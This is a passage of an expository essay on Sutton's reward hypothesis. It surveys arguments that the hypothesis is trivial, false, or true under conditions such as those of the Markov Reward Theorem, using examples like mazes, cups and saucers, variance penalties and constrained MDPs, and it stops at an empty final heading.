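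Brown also has a counterpart to the zero reward, the number of integers. Every action maximises this number, because no action can change it. So it is not enough to define the good as something that all right actions maximise. Brown further requires that only right actions maximise it, which corresponds to the demand that a reward separate desired behaviour from the rest.

Brown argues that consequentialism has content even when "the good" is defined this broadly. It implies that exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds gives the right verdicts for every agent and every set of options, and some moral theories have no such ranking. One of Brown's examples is the rule that an option is right if it contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative.

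- With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the options worth 100 and 120 are right and the option worth 80 is wrong.
- With options worth 100, 80 and 60, the threshold is 80, so the options worth 100 and 80 are both right.

A ranking must put 100 above 80 to match the first verdict and treat them as equal to match the second. No single ranking can do both, even though the rule is clear and easy to follow.

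Brown finds two other kinds of theory that are hard to express as maximizing a single ranking. One kind gives different agents different aims, such as a rule that each person must avoid violating rights even if others will then violate more. The other kind allows moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, which maximizing would count as right.

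How much of this applies to reward depends on what can vary under the hypothesis. In Sutton's statement, each agent can have its own reward, so agents with different aims are not a problem. The 80 per cent rule is a problem if one reward must work for every set of options. It stops being a problem if the designer can write a new reward whenever the options change, but the hypothesis then loses much of its content.

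Philosophers haven't settled whether every theory can be rewritten in consequentialist form. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether we should rewrite a theory this way, if we can. The same question arises for a reward that someone has fitted to a known goal, and the answer depends on whether the reward is useful for anything that a plain description of the goal is not.

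### Restrictions that restore content

To make the hypothesis more than trivial, a defender can restrict which rewards count. One natural restriction, based on the word "received", is that the agent must be able to compute the reward from what it receives. This usually excludes the change-in-utility reward, because that reward depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues need a further condition on preferences to obtain a Markov reward.

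But the policy-copying reward meets the computability requirement, because an agent that can carry out a policy already receives the information the policy uses, and comparing its action with the prescribed one takes little extra computation. Requiring computability therefore makes the hypothesis substantive for goals that are rankings of histories but leaves it trivial for goals that are single memoryless policies. Some goals fall between these because they allow several policies. One example is always moving in the same direction, which no Markov reward on the squares of a grid can express.

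A stricter defender can require that the reward be fixed before the behaviour is known. The policy-copying reward fails this test when an observer is trying to explain behaviour, because the observer has to see what the agent does in each state before filling in the formula. If the observer builds the reward from the robot's moves on Monday and keeps it fixed on Tuesday, the observer can use it to predict that the robot will make the same moves on the same squares. But the observer could have predicted this without mentioning reward, by assuming that the robot's habits would not change. The observer still has no prediction for squares the robot didn't visit on Monday.

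A designer, by contrast, can choose a policy in advance and reward the agent for following it. This is sometimes appropriate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention figure skating and diving as sports in which it matters how the athlete performs and not just where they end up. Rewarding a robot skater for each prescribed movement would be reasonable, since the movements are what the designer wants. In the maze, the designer wants the robot to get out quickly, and the list of moves is only a means to that.

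The two rewards lead to different behavior when the maze changes. Suppose someone bricks up the exit of the short route. Under the policy-copying reward, with 0 for the prescribed move and −1 for any other, the robot walks up to the bricks and keeps pushing against them, because that is still the prescribed move and its reward is still 0. Turning back to the long route would give a total reward of −1 or lower. Under the reward of +1 at the exit with a discount factor of 0.9, pushing against the bricks yields no reward, so turning back is now the better plan, and the designer doesn't have to change the reward.

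Requiring a reward to carry over to new environments excludes the policy-copying reward in the maze. This requirement also fits the reason researchers often give for using rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in contrast to the policy. The policy-copying reward has none of these advantages, because it is just the policy in another form.

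Research on inverse reinforcement learning has had to deal with the fact that a policy can be optimal for many different rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and for any policy these include zero. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) reports that most later work aimed only to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments presented to the learner. For that purpose, a reward for copying the policy is as good as any other.

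Observing an agent in several environments can rule out many of the rewards that fit its behaviour in just one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest asking a driver to cross different terrains, or watching a mouse in a number of environments. They show that with the right choice of environments, an observer can eliminate the ambiguity that comes from seeing too little behaviour. However, observation can't rule out the zero reward, which is compatible with anything the mouse does in any environment. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that the mouse is not indifferent to everything.

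Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) get further in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by assuming an agent that also values some randomness in its choices. Such an agent takes better actions more often but not always, so how often it takes each action is evidence of how much better some actions are than others. An agent with a reward of zero would choose evenly among its options, which an observer could notice. Cao and colleagues prove that if such an agent has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, its behaviour in both reveals the reward up to an added constant.

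A defender of the policy-copying reward can patch it by adding a list of prescribed moves for the bricked-up maze, so that it fits both mazes. But someone has to work out those moves first, and a third maze will need a third list. New environments therefore test a reward only if it is fixed before anyone knows how the agent behaves in them. The claim that an agent is maximising a particular reward can then turn out to be wrong. If an observer infers from two mazes that the robot is maximising a reward for getting out quickly, and then finds it standing beside an open exit in the third, the observer has to give up the inference.

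## The view that the hypothesis is false

People who call the reward hypothesis false usually attack a version that gives the designer much less freedom. It says that for any goal and any environment, some Markov reward over the environment's existing states expresses the goal. This is close to the McGill version, which Abel and Herrmann also gave their Edinburgh students. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and critics have found several. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate conclude that their counterexamples disprove the hypothesis itself. But Sutton's sentence mentions neither Markov rewards nor fixed states, so one has to check which word of his sentence each counterexample affects.

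### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward Alice chooses. This separates the question of what a task is from the question of how Alice can convey it to Bob. They let a task take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must have a higher expected return than every policy outside it. An example from the Edinburgh lecture is to reach the goal in fewer than ten steps on average.
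- An ordering of policies. Alice might rank some policies as great, some as good and some as disastrous, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Alice ranks particular runs, so she can care about how Bob reaches the goal as well as whether he does.

They consider only finite environments and deterministic policies, and they treat the discount factor as part of the environment. Their main theorem, which they prove with one small example, is that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

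### A cup and a saucer

Suppose a robot passes through room A and then room B, whatever it does. Both rooms contain cups and saucers, and the robot takes one item from each. The designer wants it to come out with a cup and a saucer, in either order. The state is just the room the robot is in. (Abel and colleagues give the example abstractly, as two states in which the agent must choose different actions.)

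A Markov reward assigns a number to each item in each room. The rewards for a cup and a saucer are a₁ and a₂ in room A, and b₁ and b₂ in room B.

| Taken in A, then in B | Return if the state is only the room | Return if the state also records the item carried |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, saucer | a₁ + b₂ | 1 |
| Saucer, cup | a₂ + b₁ | 1 |
| Cup, cup | a₁ + b₁ | 0 |
| Saucer, saucer | a₂ + b₂ | 0 |

Ranking "cup, saucer" above "cup, cup" requires b₂ to be greater than b₁, because the robot does the same thing in room A either way. Ranking "saucer, cup" above "saucer, saucer" requires b₁ to be greater than b₂. No choice of rewards can meet both requirements. Discounting doesn't remove the conflict, because it multiplies both of room B's rewards by the same factor.

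To fix this, as with the bell in the maze, the designer has to make the state record what the robot took in room A. The designer can then give +1 in room B for taking whichever item the robot lacks, and 0 otherwise, which produces the last column of the table. This meets both the weaker and the stronger standard, because the expected return is the probability of ending up with one of each, even for policies that involve chance.

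More generally, a Markov reward can capture a set of acceptable policies only if it is possible to get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The agent can always improve a non-optimal policy through such changes, and if it starts from an acceptable policy, each change leads to another acceptable policy because the return never falls. "Cup, saucer" and "saucer, cup" differ in both rooms, so changing one room at a time produces a matching pair, which is not acceptable. The task of always moving in the same direction on a grid fails for the same reason, because "always left" and "always up" differ on every square.

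Abel and colleagues use this fact in the reward-finding algorithm that the McGill slides describe. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with other policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because if the acceptable policies do better than those, they do better than all the others.

A defender can reply that the example depends on a poor description of the state. What the robot is carrying matters to the task, so the state should include it under Sutton and Barto's rule. Bowling and colleagues point out that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same states. Abel and colleagues answer that they take the environment as given to the designer, and that letting the reward depend on history raises the question of whether the states must change too.

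The dispute is over what "received" means. The counterexample holds if the reward has to be a function of the state the agent already sees, but if the reward can be any number that arrives at each step, the designer can keep track of the cup and set the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar case in which the agent alternates between two states forever. No Markov reward produces the desired ordering of the four policies, but a reward machine, which adds a small memory to the reward, does.

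### How many tasks have a reward

To find out whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks in small environments. Each data point came from 200 random sets of acceptable policies. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, how random the environment was, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

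In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The share with a reward fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew larger, and most strikingly as the policies in them became more different. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to their environments, but differences matter because it must be possible to move between acceptable policies by changing the action in one state at a time. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and each has eight neighbours that differ from it in one state. Two different policies drawn at random from the 81 are therefore neighbours only 10 per cent of the time, and a pair must be neighbours to be the acceptable set.

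The share also depends on whether the acceptable policies must have equal returns. Suppose the designer of the two-room task accepts anything except two saucers. If the three acceptable policies must have equal returns, a cup and a saucer must get the same reward within each room, so two saucers have the same return as the acceptable policies. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, the designer can give a reward of 1 per cup, so two saucers return 0 and the acceptable policies return 1 or 2. In the experiment, many sets had a reward under this looser requirement but not under the stricter one.

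These results show that inexpressible tasks are common among all the tasks one could define, but not necessarily among the tasks people want done, because a random pair of policies is unlikely to serve any purpose. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore accept the figures and argue that it covers only "what we mean by goals and purposes", in Sutton's words.

### Penalising risk

Memory repairs the two-room task completely, but some kinds of aversion to risk are harder to deal with. Suppose that chance first gives 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the agent then adds 0 or 1. The designer wants a high total but dislikes variation, and scores each policy by its average total minus k times the variance. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

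| Policy | Total after 0, after 1 | Mean | Variance | Score | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the opposite number | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always add 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25k | 0.75 |
| Always add 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25k | −0.25 |
| Add the same number | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − k | −2 |

Adding the opposite number is better than always adding 1 when k is greater than 2. If the state doesn't record the first number, a memoryless agent cannot follow this policy. If the state does record it, a Markov reward can make the policy optimal. For example, the designer can give a reward of 2 for adding 1 after a 0, a reward of 1 for adding 0 after a 1, and no reward otherwise. The expected returns, in the order of the table, are then 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so this reward also ranks all four policies correctly for k = 3.

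It fails once policies can involve chance. Suppose the agent adds 1 after a 0 but tosses a coin after a 1. The total is 1 with probability 3/4 and 2 otherwise, so the mean is 1.25, the variance is 0.1875 and the score is about 0.69. This is lower than the score for adding the opposite and the score for always adding 1. But the coin-tossing policy is an even mixture of those two policies, so under any reward its expected return is halfway between theirs and cannot be below both. No reward can therefore reproduce the whole ordering, even if it depends on the entire history. This is because the score depends on variance, which is a property of a collection of runs, while expected return averages a number computed from each run separately.

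This looks like a real counterexample to the words "expected value" in Sutton's sentence. The defender's best reply is to question the goal. Always adding 1 gives at least as high a total as adding the opposite, whichever number comes first, and half the time it gives 2 instead of 1. Someone who rejects always adding 1 is giving up a higher total, with no risk of a lower one, to keep the results more even. A higher total is sometimes worse, as with the dose of a drug, but then a reward for hitting the right total expresses what the person wants.

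Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50 per cent chance of $2,000,000. Economists describe this caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can turn an existing return into such a utility if it must preserve the ranking of all conceivable trajectories and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under those conditions, a Markov reward can only rescale the return and add a constant.

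If utility is the square root of the total, for example, going from 0 to 1 is worth 1, while going from 1 to 2 is worth about 0.41, so the reward for adding 1 has to depend on the running total. It can if the state includes the running total (and the time, if there is discounting). Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the state reveals the whole path that led to it, but they object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. This objection is weaker against a running total, which requires a counter, not detailed knowledge of the environment. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that a single reward can represent risk-averse *utilities*, but that doesn't cover a penalty on variance.

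### Several objectives

Many tasks have more than one objective. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to keep down travel time, energy use and the expected harm to people, animals and property. Skalse and Abate treat each objective as a reward with its own expected return, and consider several rules for ranking policies by these returns. One rule ranks policies by the first objective and uses the others only to break ties. Another ranks them by their lowest return, and a third by the number of returns that reach a threshold. A fourth maximises one return, provided that another reaches a threshold.

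They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking is equivalent to one based on a weighted sum of the objectives. None of the four rules meets this condition except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective is always the worst. The result resembles economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individuals' preferences into those of a group.

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The first brings 10 parcels to the north village, the second brings 10 to the south village, and the third brings 4 to each. A designer who cares about the worse-off village prefers the third. But if north has weight w and south has weight 1 − w, the first two routes score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The third route always scores 4, so no choice of weights ranks it first. Vamplew and colleagues describe this limitation when they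 say that adding up weighted objectives can miss the best compromise.

A defender can point out that a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. If the state records the deliveries, the designer can give a reward at the end of the run equal to the smaller of the two villages' totals, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the other routes. However, this reward measures fairness within each run, while Skalse and Abate's rule compares the villages' *average* deliveries. By their rule, tossing a coin between the two one-sided routes is best, because each village then gets 5 on average. No reward makes the coin toss better than both of those routes, for the same reason that no reward could reproduce the penalty on variance. Much of the argument is therefore about the use of expected value rather than about the reward being scalar.

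Strict priorities are another of Vamplew and colleagues' examples. The usual way to approximate one is with a large penalty. Suppose the car loses 1,000,000 points for an accident and earns up to 100 for a smoother ride. It will then take on an additional accident risk of just under 1 in 10,000 to gain the full 100 points. A larger penalty reduces the acceptable risk but never to zero, whereas a strict priority on safety rules out any such trade. A defender can reply that people who say "safety first" still drive to the cinema, so they may not mean a strict priority. Bowling and colleagues prove the hypothesis under conditions that exclude strict priorities.

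Several rewards can sometimes replace memory. Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that several Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room task, one reward can count cups and another saucers, and a policy is acceptable if both counts reach 1. This separates the mixed pairs from the matching ones even though the state is still only the room.

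Vamplew and colleagues also have practical objections to the phrase "well thought of" in the hypothesis. Suppose one trip costs 5 in time and 2 in energy, and another costs 2 in time and 5 in energy. An agent that sees only the total receives −7 for both. If energy becomes twice as important, the trips cost 9 and 12, but the agent cannot work this out from its past rewards. An agent that received the two numbers separately could adapt at once. It could also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. In Vamplew and colleagues' example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system can recognise that the trade-off is new and stop or call a person.

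Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a single reward is the general problem and that multi-objective methods are for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. This is mathematically correct, but if every goal did have a suitable scalar reward, longer lists would add nothing to what a designer could express, so the reply can't replace the counterexamples. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal rewards, as animals evolved separate drives. They think it is more practical to build the objectives in explicitly, which is again a judgement about usefulness.

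### Constraints on the average

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári reached a similar conclusion in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) from constrained problems, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected return from another above a threshold. He mentions a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

His worked example has two states, left and right. The agent can stay or move right from the left state, but can only stay once it is in the right state. It receives two rewards, called output and safety here. Both are 0 for staying on the left and +1 for staying on the right. Moving from left to right earns +1 in output but −1 in safety. Only the first step counts, and the expected safety reward must be at least 0.

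Suppose the agent starts on the left 80 per cent of the time, and write m for the probability that it moves when it does:

Expected output = 0.2 + 0.8m

Expected safety = 0.2 − 0.8m

The constraint limits m to at most 0.25, so the best policy moves a quarter of the time and has an expected output of 0.4. Never moving gives only 0.2, and always moving breaks the constraint.

The natural way to merge the rewards is to add them, with a weight λ on safety. Moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent should always move if λ is below 1 and never move if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, all policies tie, including those that break the constraint, so no weight makes moving a quarter of the time the only optimal policy.

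A designer can put a ban on a particular event into the reward by attaching a large penalty to that event, but this doesn't work for Szepesvári's constraint on an average. The designer could add a spinner to the state and reward the agent for moving only when the spinner lands on a certain quarter of the dial, but would first have to work out that a quarter is the right fraction, which changes with the starting probabilities. The common view is more optimistic. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) accepts that one can typically put constraints into the reward, although stating them directly may be easier.

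Szepesvári found a way to partly defend the hypothesis. The agent gradually improves its policy for the current weighted sum, while a faster process adjusts the weight, raising it when the agent violates the constraint and lowering it when the agent more than satisfies it. In a small simulation where the correct answer was to choose an action half the time, the policy settled at one half. With the speeds reversed, it kept swinging between never choosing the action and always choosing it. The successful agent is following a single number at every moment, but the definition of that number keeps changing, so the goal is not to maximise any one reward.

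The objection from constrained problems concerns the word "maximization". A defender may reply that a threshold is usually shorthand for a trade-off, and that a government wouldn't really shut down an economy to prevent one infection above its target. This reply fails when the threshold is meant literally. Szepesvári concluded that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for constrained problems, but distinguished it from a broader reading that treats it as advice to concentrate on problems with one objective. That advice is supported by the fact that methods developed for a single reward can be reused for constrained problems.

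### Required diversity

A guard who should patrol the left and right corridors equally often illustrates Littman's challenge from diversity of behaviour, which Bochman recorded. If the guard only has to alternate, the designer can include the last corridor visited in the state and reward switching. If the guard has to choose at random, tossing a coin can at best tie with the better of two fixed policies, always going left and always going right.

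Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues study a broad class of such goals in *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), those that depend on how the agent divides its time among the states. They include pure exploration, where the aim is to spread visits widely, and constrained problems. The researchers show that no stationary (unchanging) reward can express these goals. They instead set up a game in which one player chooses the policy and another chooses the rewards. Reward is enough in their sense only because, like Szepesvári's adjustable weight, it changes in response to what the agent does.

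A defender of the hypothesis can reply that diversity may serve another goal, which the designer can reward instead. If the guard varies the route so that a thief cannot predict it, the purpose is to prevent theft, and the designer can give −1 for each theft. A thief who learns from past patrols will steal more when the route is predictable, so predictable routes will earn less reward and the designer doesn't need to reward randomness itself. The same reply covers a robot that explores in order to find something. It doesn't cover cases where the distribution is itself the aim, such as a lottery that must give each applicant an equal chance. Whether the counterexample succeeds therefore depends on whether this kind of fairness is one of our "purposes", which it seems to be.

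### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call their remaining class modal tasks. These depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their main example is the instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

Two mazes can have the same squares and the same moves but differ in one door, which locks behind the robot in the first maze and stays open in the second. If the robot goes through and stays on the far side, it breaks the instruction in the first maze but not in the second. A Markov reward that is the same for both mazes gives this run the same return in each, so the return does not reflect whether the robot broke the instruction.

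But the designer can use a different reward in each maze. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any particular environment, some ordinary reward orders the policies correctly. Modal tasks therefore refute the claim that each goal has one reward that works in every environment, but not the weaker claim that each goal has some reward for each environment.

Abel and colleagues found a related difficulty with ordinary tasks. In their example, an agent must take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, whichever of two environments it is in. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. Correct behaviour therefore leaves the agent in a different state in each environment, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both. A reward that also depends on the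 action would solve this example, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards too.

Skalse and Abate think that a separate reward for each environment is not good enough. To write one for the instruction about returning, the designer would have to list all the states from which return is possible, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let an agent work in an environment that nobody has mapped. A defender might answer that people usually want to be able to return because they may later need to, and that an agent rewarded for meeting the later need would keep its way back open. Skalse and Abate want modal tasks because such foresight can fail. If an agent trains in a simulation that underestimates some danger, an instruction to stay away from states that could quickly lead to harm may protect it better than an instruction to avoid the harm itself.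 They therefore object to the phrase "well thought of" in the hypothesis, because the reward exists but the designer can find it only after learning what the agent was supposed to discover.

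## The view that it is true of goals that meet certain conditions

One can read Sutton's sentence as a rule that holds within limits, with the counterexamples showing where it stops applying. On this reading, it is neither empty nor refuted. Similarly, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight gets too heavy, and physicists kept that rule and worked out where the limit is.

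Bowling and colleagues first translate each phrase of the reward hypothesis into mathematics, which takes four assumptions. They then look for the conditions, or axioms, that a goal has to meet for the translated hypothesis to be true. They say at the outset that their work "will not conclude with a simple affirmation or refutation".

### Translating the sentence

The first assumption is that "goals and purposes" are preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. For example, a lottery might give an 80 per cent chance of leaving the maze in 5 steps and a 20 per cent chance of leaving in 25. The environment affects which lotteries the agent can bring about, but not how the agent ranks them.

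The second assumption extends the ranking to policies. A policy run for n steps produces a lottery over histories of length n. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good as the other's for every n from some point onwards.

The third assumption gives a meaning to the "cumulative sum". Each step has a reward and also its own discount factor between 0 and 1, which can differ from step to step. Writing γ₁ for the factor of the first step, γ₂ for that of the second and so on, the return after n steps is

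G = R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + …

This is a plain sum if every factor is 1, and the usual discounted return if every factor is 0.9. A factor of 0 removes all later rewards from the sum, which is one way to represent the end of a run.

The comparison of expected returns also has to hold from some step onwards. Suppose one policy earns 100 on the first step and 1 on every later step, while another earns nothing at first and 2 on every later step. Both totals grow without limit, so their infinite sums can't rank the policies. But the second policy's total catches up at step 101 and is higher at every later step, so the second policy is better. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. If one policy's total keeps alternating between 1 and 0 while another's stays at one half, neither policy is at least as good as the other. Such cases don't contradict the hypothesis, because the goal and the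 reward both leave the pair unranked.

The fourth assumption is that "well thought of" means that the two rankings agree, which is the stronger standard for expressing a goal. Designers can test for this agreement in practice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that compares a person's preferences over lotteries of trajectories with those implied by a proposed reward. The metric can mislead a designer if the person's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

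### Four conditions from utility theory

Bowling and colleagues take four of their five conditions from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s as an account of rational choice under risk. For any lotteries A, B and C:

- **Completeness:** A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
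- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Completeness allows ties, but not values that a person cannot compare at all.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when ranking gambles by the expected value of some utility function reproduces them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe how to construct one. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the utility is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the person considers equally good. If a designer considers the long route as good as a 70 per cent chance of the short route and a 30 per cent chance of the pit, the long route has a utility of 0.7. The values 1 and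 0 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

Once every history has a utility, a reward defined as the change in utility already satisfies the fourth assumption. But that reward depends on the whole history, so a Markov reward requires a fifth condition.

### The fifth condition

Suppose a step gives a reward of 1 and has a factor of 0.9. If the future that follows is worth 10 on its own, the step and the future together are worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the future is worth 4, they are worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The step reduces the difference between the two futures from 6 to 5.4, which is 0.9 times as large. It scales the difference between any other two futures by 0.9 too, because the reward of 1 is added to both and the factor multiplies the value of each.

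The fifth condition is that every step works like this. Each step t must have a single factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, by which it multiplies the difference between any two futures. In terms of utility, with t·A meaning "step t and then A":

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues call the condition Temporal γ-Indifference. They want to state it as a fact about preferences, without mentioning utility, so they move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t). The weights on each side then add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. In the example, the condition says that a person must be indifferent between two gambles:

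- a 52.6 per cent chance of the step followed by the better future, and otherwise the worse future without the step;
- a 52.6 per cent chance of the step followed by the worse future, and otherwise the better future without the step.

Both gambles are worth about 7.16. The condition is easier to grasp when the factor is 1, because the chances are then even. A fair coin decides which of two histories happens, and one of the two has to begin with an extra step. The person must not mind which history gets the extra step, even if they much prefer one history to the other.

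The condition explains what goes wrong with the cup and the saucer. The designer prefers that the robot take a saucer after a cup, and a cup after a saucer, so the first step reverses the order of the two futures. Multiplying the difference between their values by a positive number changes only its size, and multiplying it by 0 removes it, so neither can reverse the order. If the robot can see what it is carrying, taking a saucer while holding a cup is a different step from taking a saucer while holding a saucer, and the conflict disappears.

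Bowling and colleagues give the same diagnosis for the penalty on variance and say that adding to the state solves the problem, which is only partly right. A richer state allows a reward that makes the best policy optimal. But the coin-tossing policy, an even mixture of the two best policies, scored lower than either of them, which violates independence however much memory is added. The fourth assumption requires agreement on the whole ranking, so the hypothesis still does not hold for this goal.

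### The theorem

The main result of Bowling and colleagues, which they call the Markov Reward Theorem, is that a preference relation meets all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r, a factor γ for each step and a utility function u such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that might follow it, where the empty history has a utility of 0 and the expected value of u reproduces the preferences.

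To prove that the conditions are enough, let the reward for a step be the utility of a history that contains only that step. Then apply the fifth condition to two futures, a history h and the empty history. Their utilities differ by u(h), so the condition becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula in the theorem. Applying the formula again to the second step, then to the third, gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on, which is the discounted return. The reward therefore ranks every lottery, and hence every policy, as the goal does.

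The goal determines the factors, and it determines the rewards except for their unit. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the preferences they stand for. This is why Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they stand for the same preferences.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the reward. It asks for comparisons among histories that consist of one step or of the same step twice, and works out their utilities from the gambles a person finds equally good. The factor is then

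γ(t) = u(t·t) / u(t) − 1

If a step is worth 1 when it happens once and 1.9 when it happens twice, its factor is 0.9. The formula fails for a step worth 0, which has to be tested with a different future. The work grows with the number of possible steps rather than the number of histories, so there is much less of it. This is possible only because the fifth condition lets a few short histories determine the value of all the longer ones. The algorithm does not check that the person's preferences have this structure.

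The theorem does not show that anyone's goals meet these conditions. Psychologists have found many ways people's choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern account. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person who chooses badly may still have a goal that meets the conditions. But they acknowledge that their result holds "under the presumption that all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed".

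The mathematics is secure. The current revision of the paper links to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The revision keeps the assumptions and the five conditions of the version published in 2023, but fills a gap in one half of the proof. The published proof showed that any such reward satisfies the fifth condition only for single histories, although the condition also covers lotteries. Bowling and colleagues have added a lemma that a step affects a lottery just as it affects a single history. For example, a lottery with even chances of the futures worth 10 and 4 has an average value of 7. After the step, the futures are worth 10 and 4.6, which average 7.3, the same as 1 + 0.9 × 7.

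*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean 4 proof of the older utility theorem on which this one rests, and proofs that reward models learned from human feedback satisfy transitivity and completeness under specified conditions. But any model that ranks outcomes by a single number satisfies both, even if the feedback was inconsistent. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but researchers still have to find out whether people's goals satisfy those assumptions.

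### When a sum is not enough

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had proved a closely related result a year earlier, but they described it less favourably for the hypothesis. They work with an environment whose states contain everything relevant to predicting what comes next, and they keep the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. They add memorylessness, the condition that the way the agent reached a state does not affect which future is better from there.

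One might expect such preferences to need only a Markov reward. In fact they need two numbers for each step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

A meal illustrates the multiplier. Suppose a rich starter gives 1 unit of pleasure but leaves so little appetite that the main course gives only a tenth of its usual pleasure. Skipping the starter gives no pleasure but leaves the appetite intact. With a full appetite, the best main course gives 10 units and the second best gives 9.

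| Meal | With the multiplier | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rich starter, best main course | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| No starter, second-best main course | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The first meal has the better option in each course but is much worse overall. These preferences are memoryless, because the best main course is preferable whether or not the diner had a starter. A plain sum of rewards for the separate courses cannot express them, because the meal with the higher reward in each course would always have the higher total. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that for memoryless preferences, "expected cumulative reward may not be enough".

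A plain sum is enough if preferences meet a stricter condition called additivity. This condition implies that one can choose the best option for each part of a plan separately and ignore any part that is already fixed, which the diner cannot do when planning a meal.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth condition covers both cases. With every factor equal to 1, it is equivalent to additivity. If factors may be any positive number, it is equivalent to memorylessness. (They state the second result for a factor of 0 as well, but their proof sets that case aside, and it doesn't fit. A factor of 0 makes all later futures equally good, whereas memorylessness requires the better one to stay better.)

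| Condition added to the first four | What each step needs | What a step can do to a difference of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | A reward | Leave it at 6 |
| Temporal γ-Indifference | A reward and a factor from 0 to 1 | Leave it at 6 or shrink it |
| Memorylessness | A reward and any positive multiplier | Leave it at 6, shrink it or stretch it |

The upper limit of 1 in the middle row excludes some ordinary goals. In many games, a player can pick up a token that doubles all later points. Futures worth 10 and 4 are then worth 20 and 8, so the difference between them grows from 6 to 12. Wanting the token is not irrational. The designer can apply the usual remedy by recording in the state whether the player has the token and doubling the later rewards directly.

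### Whether this is still Sutton's claim

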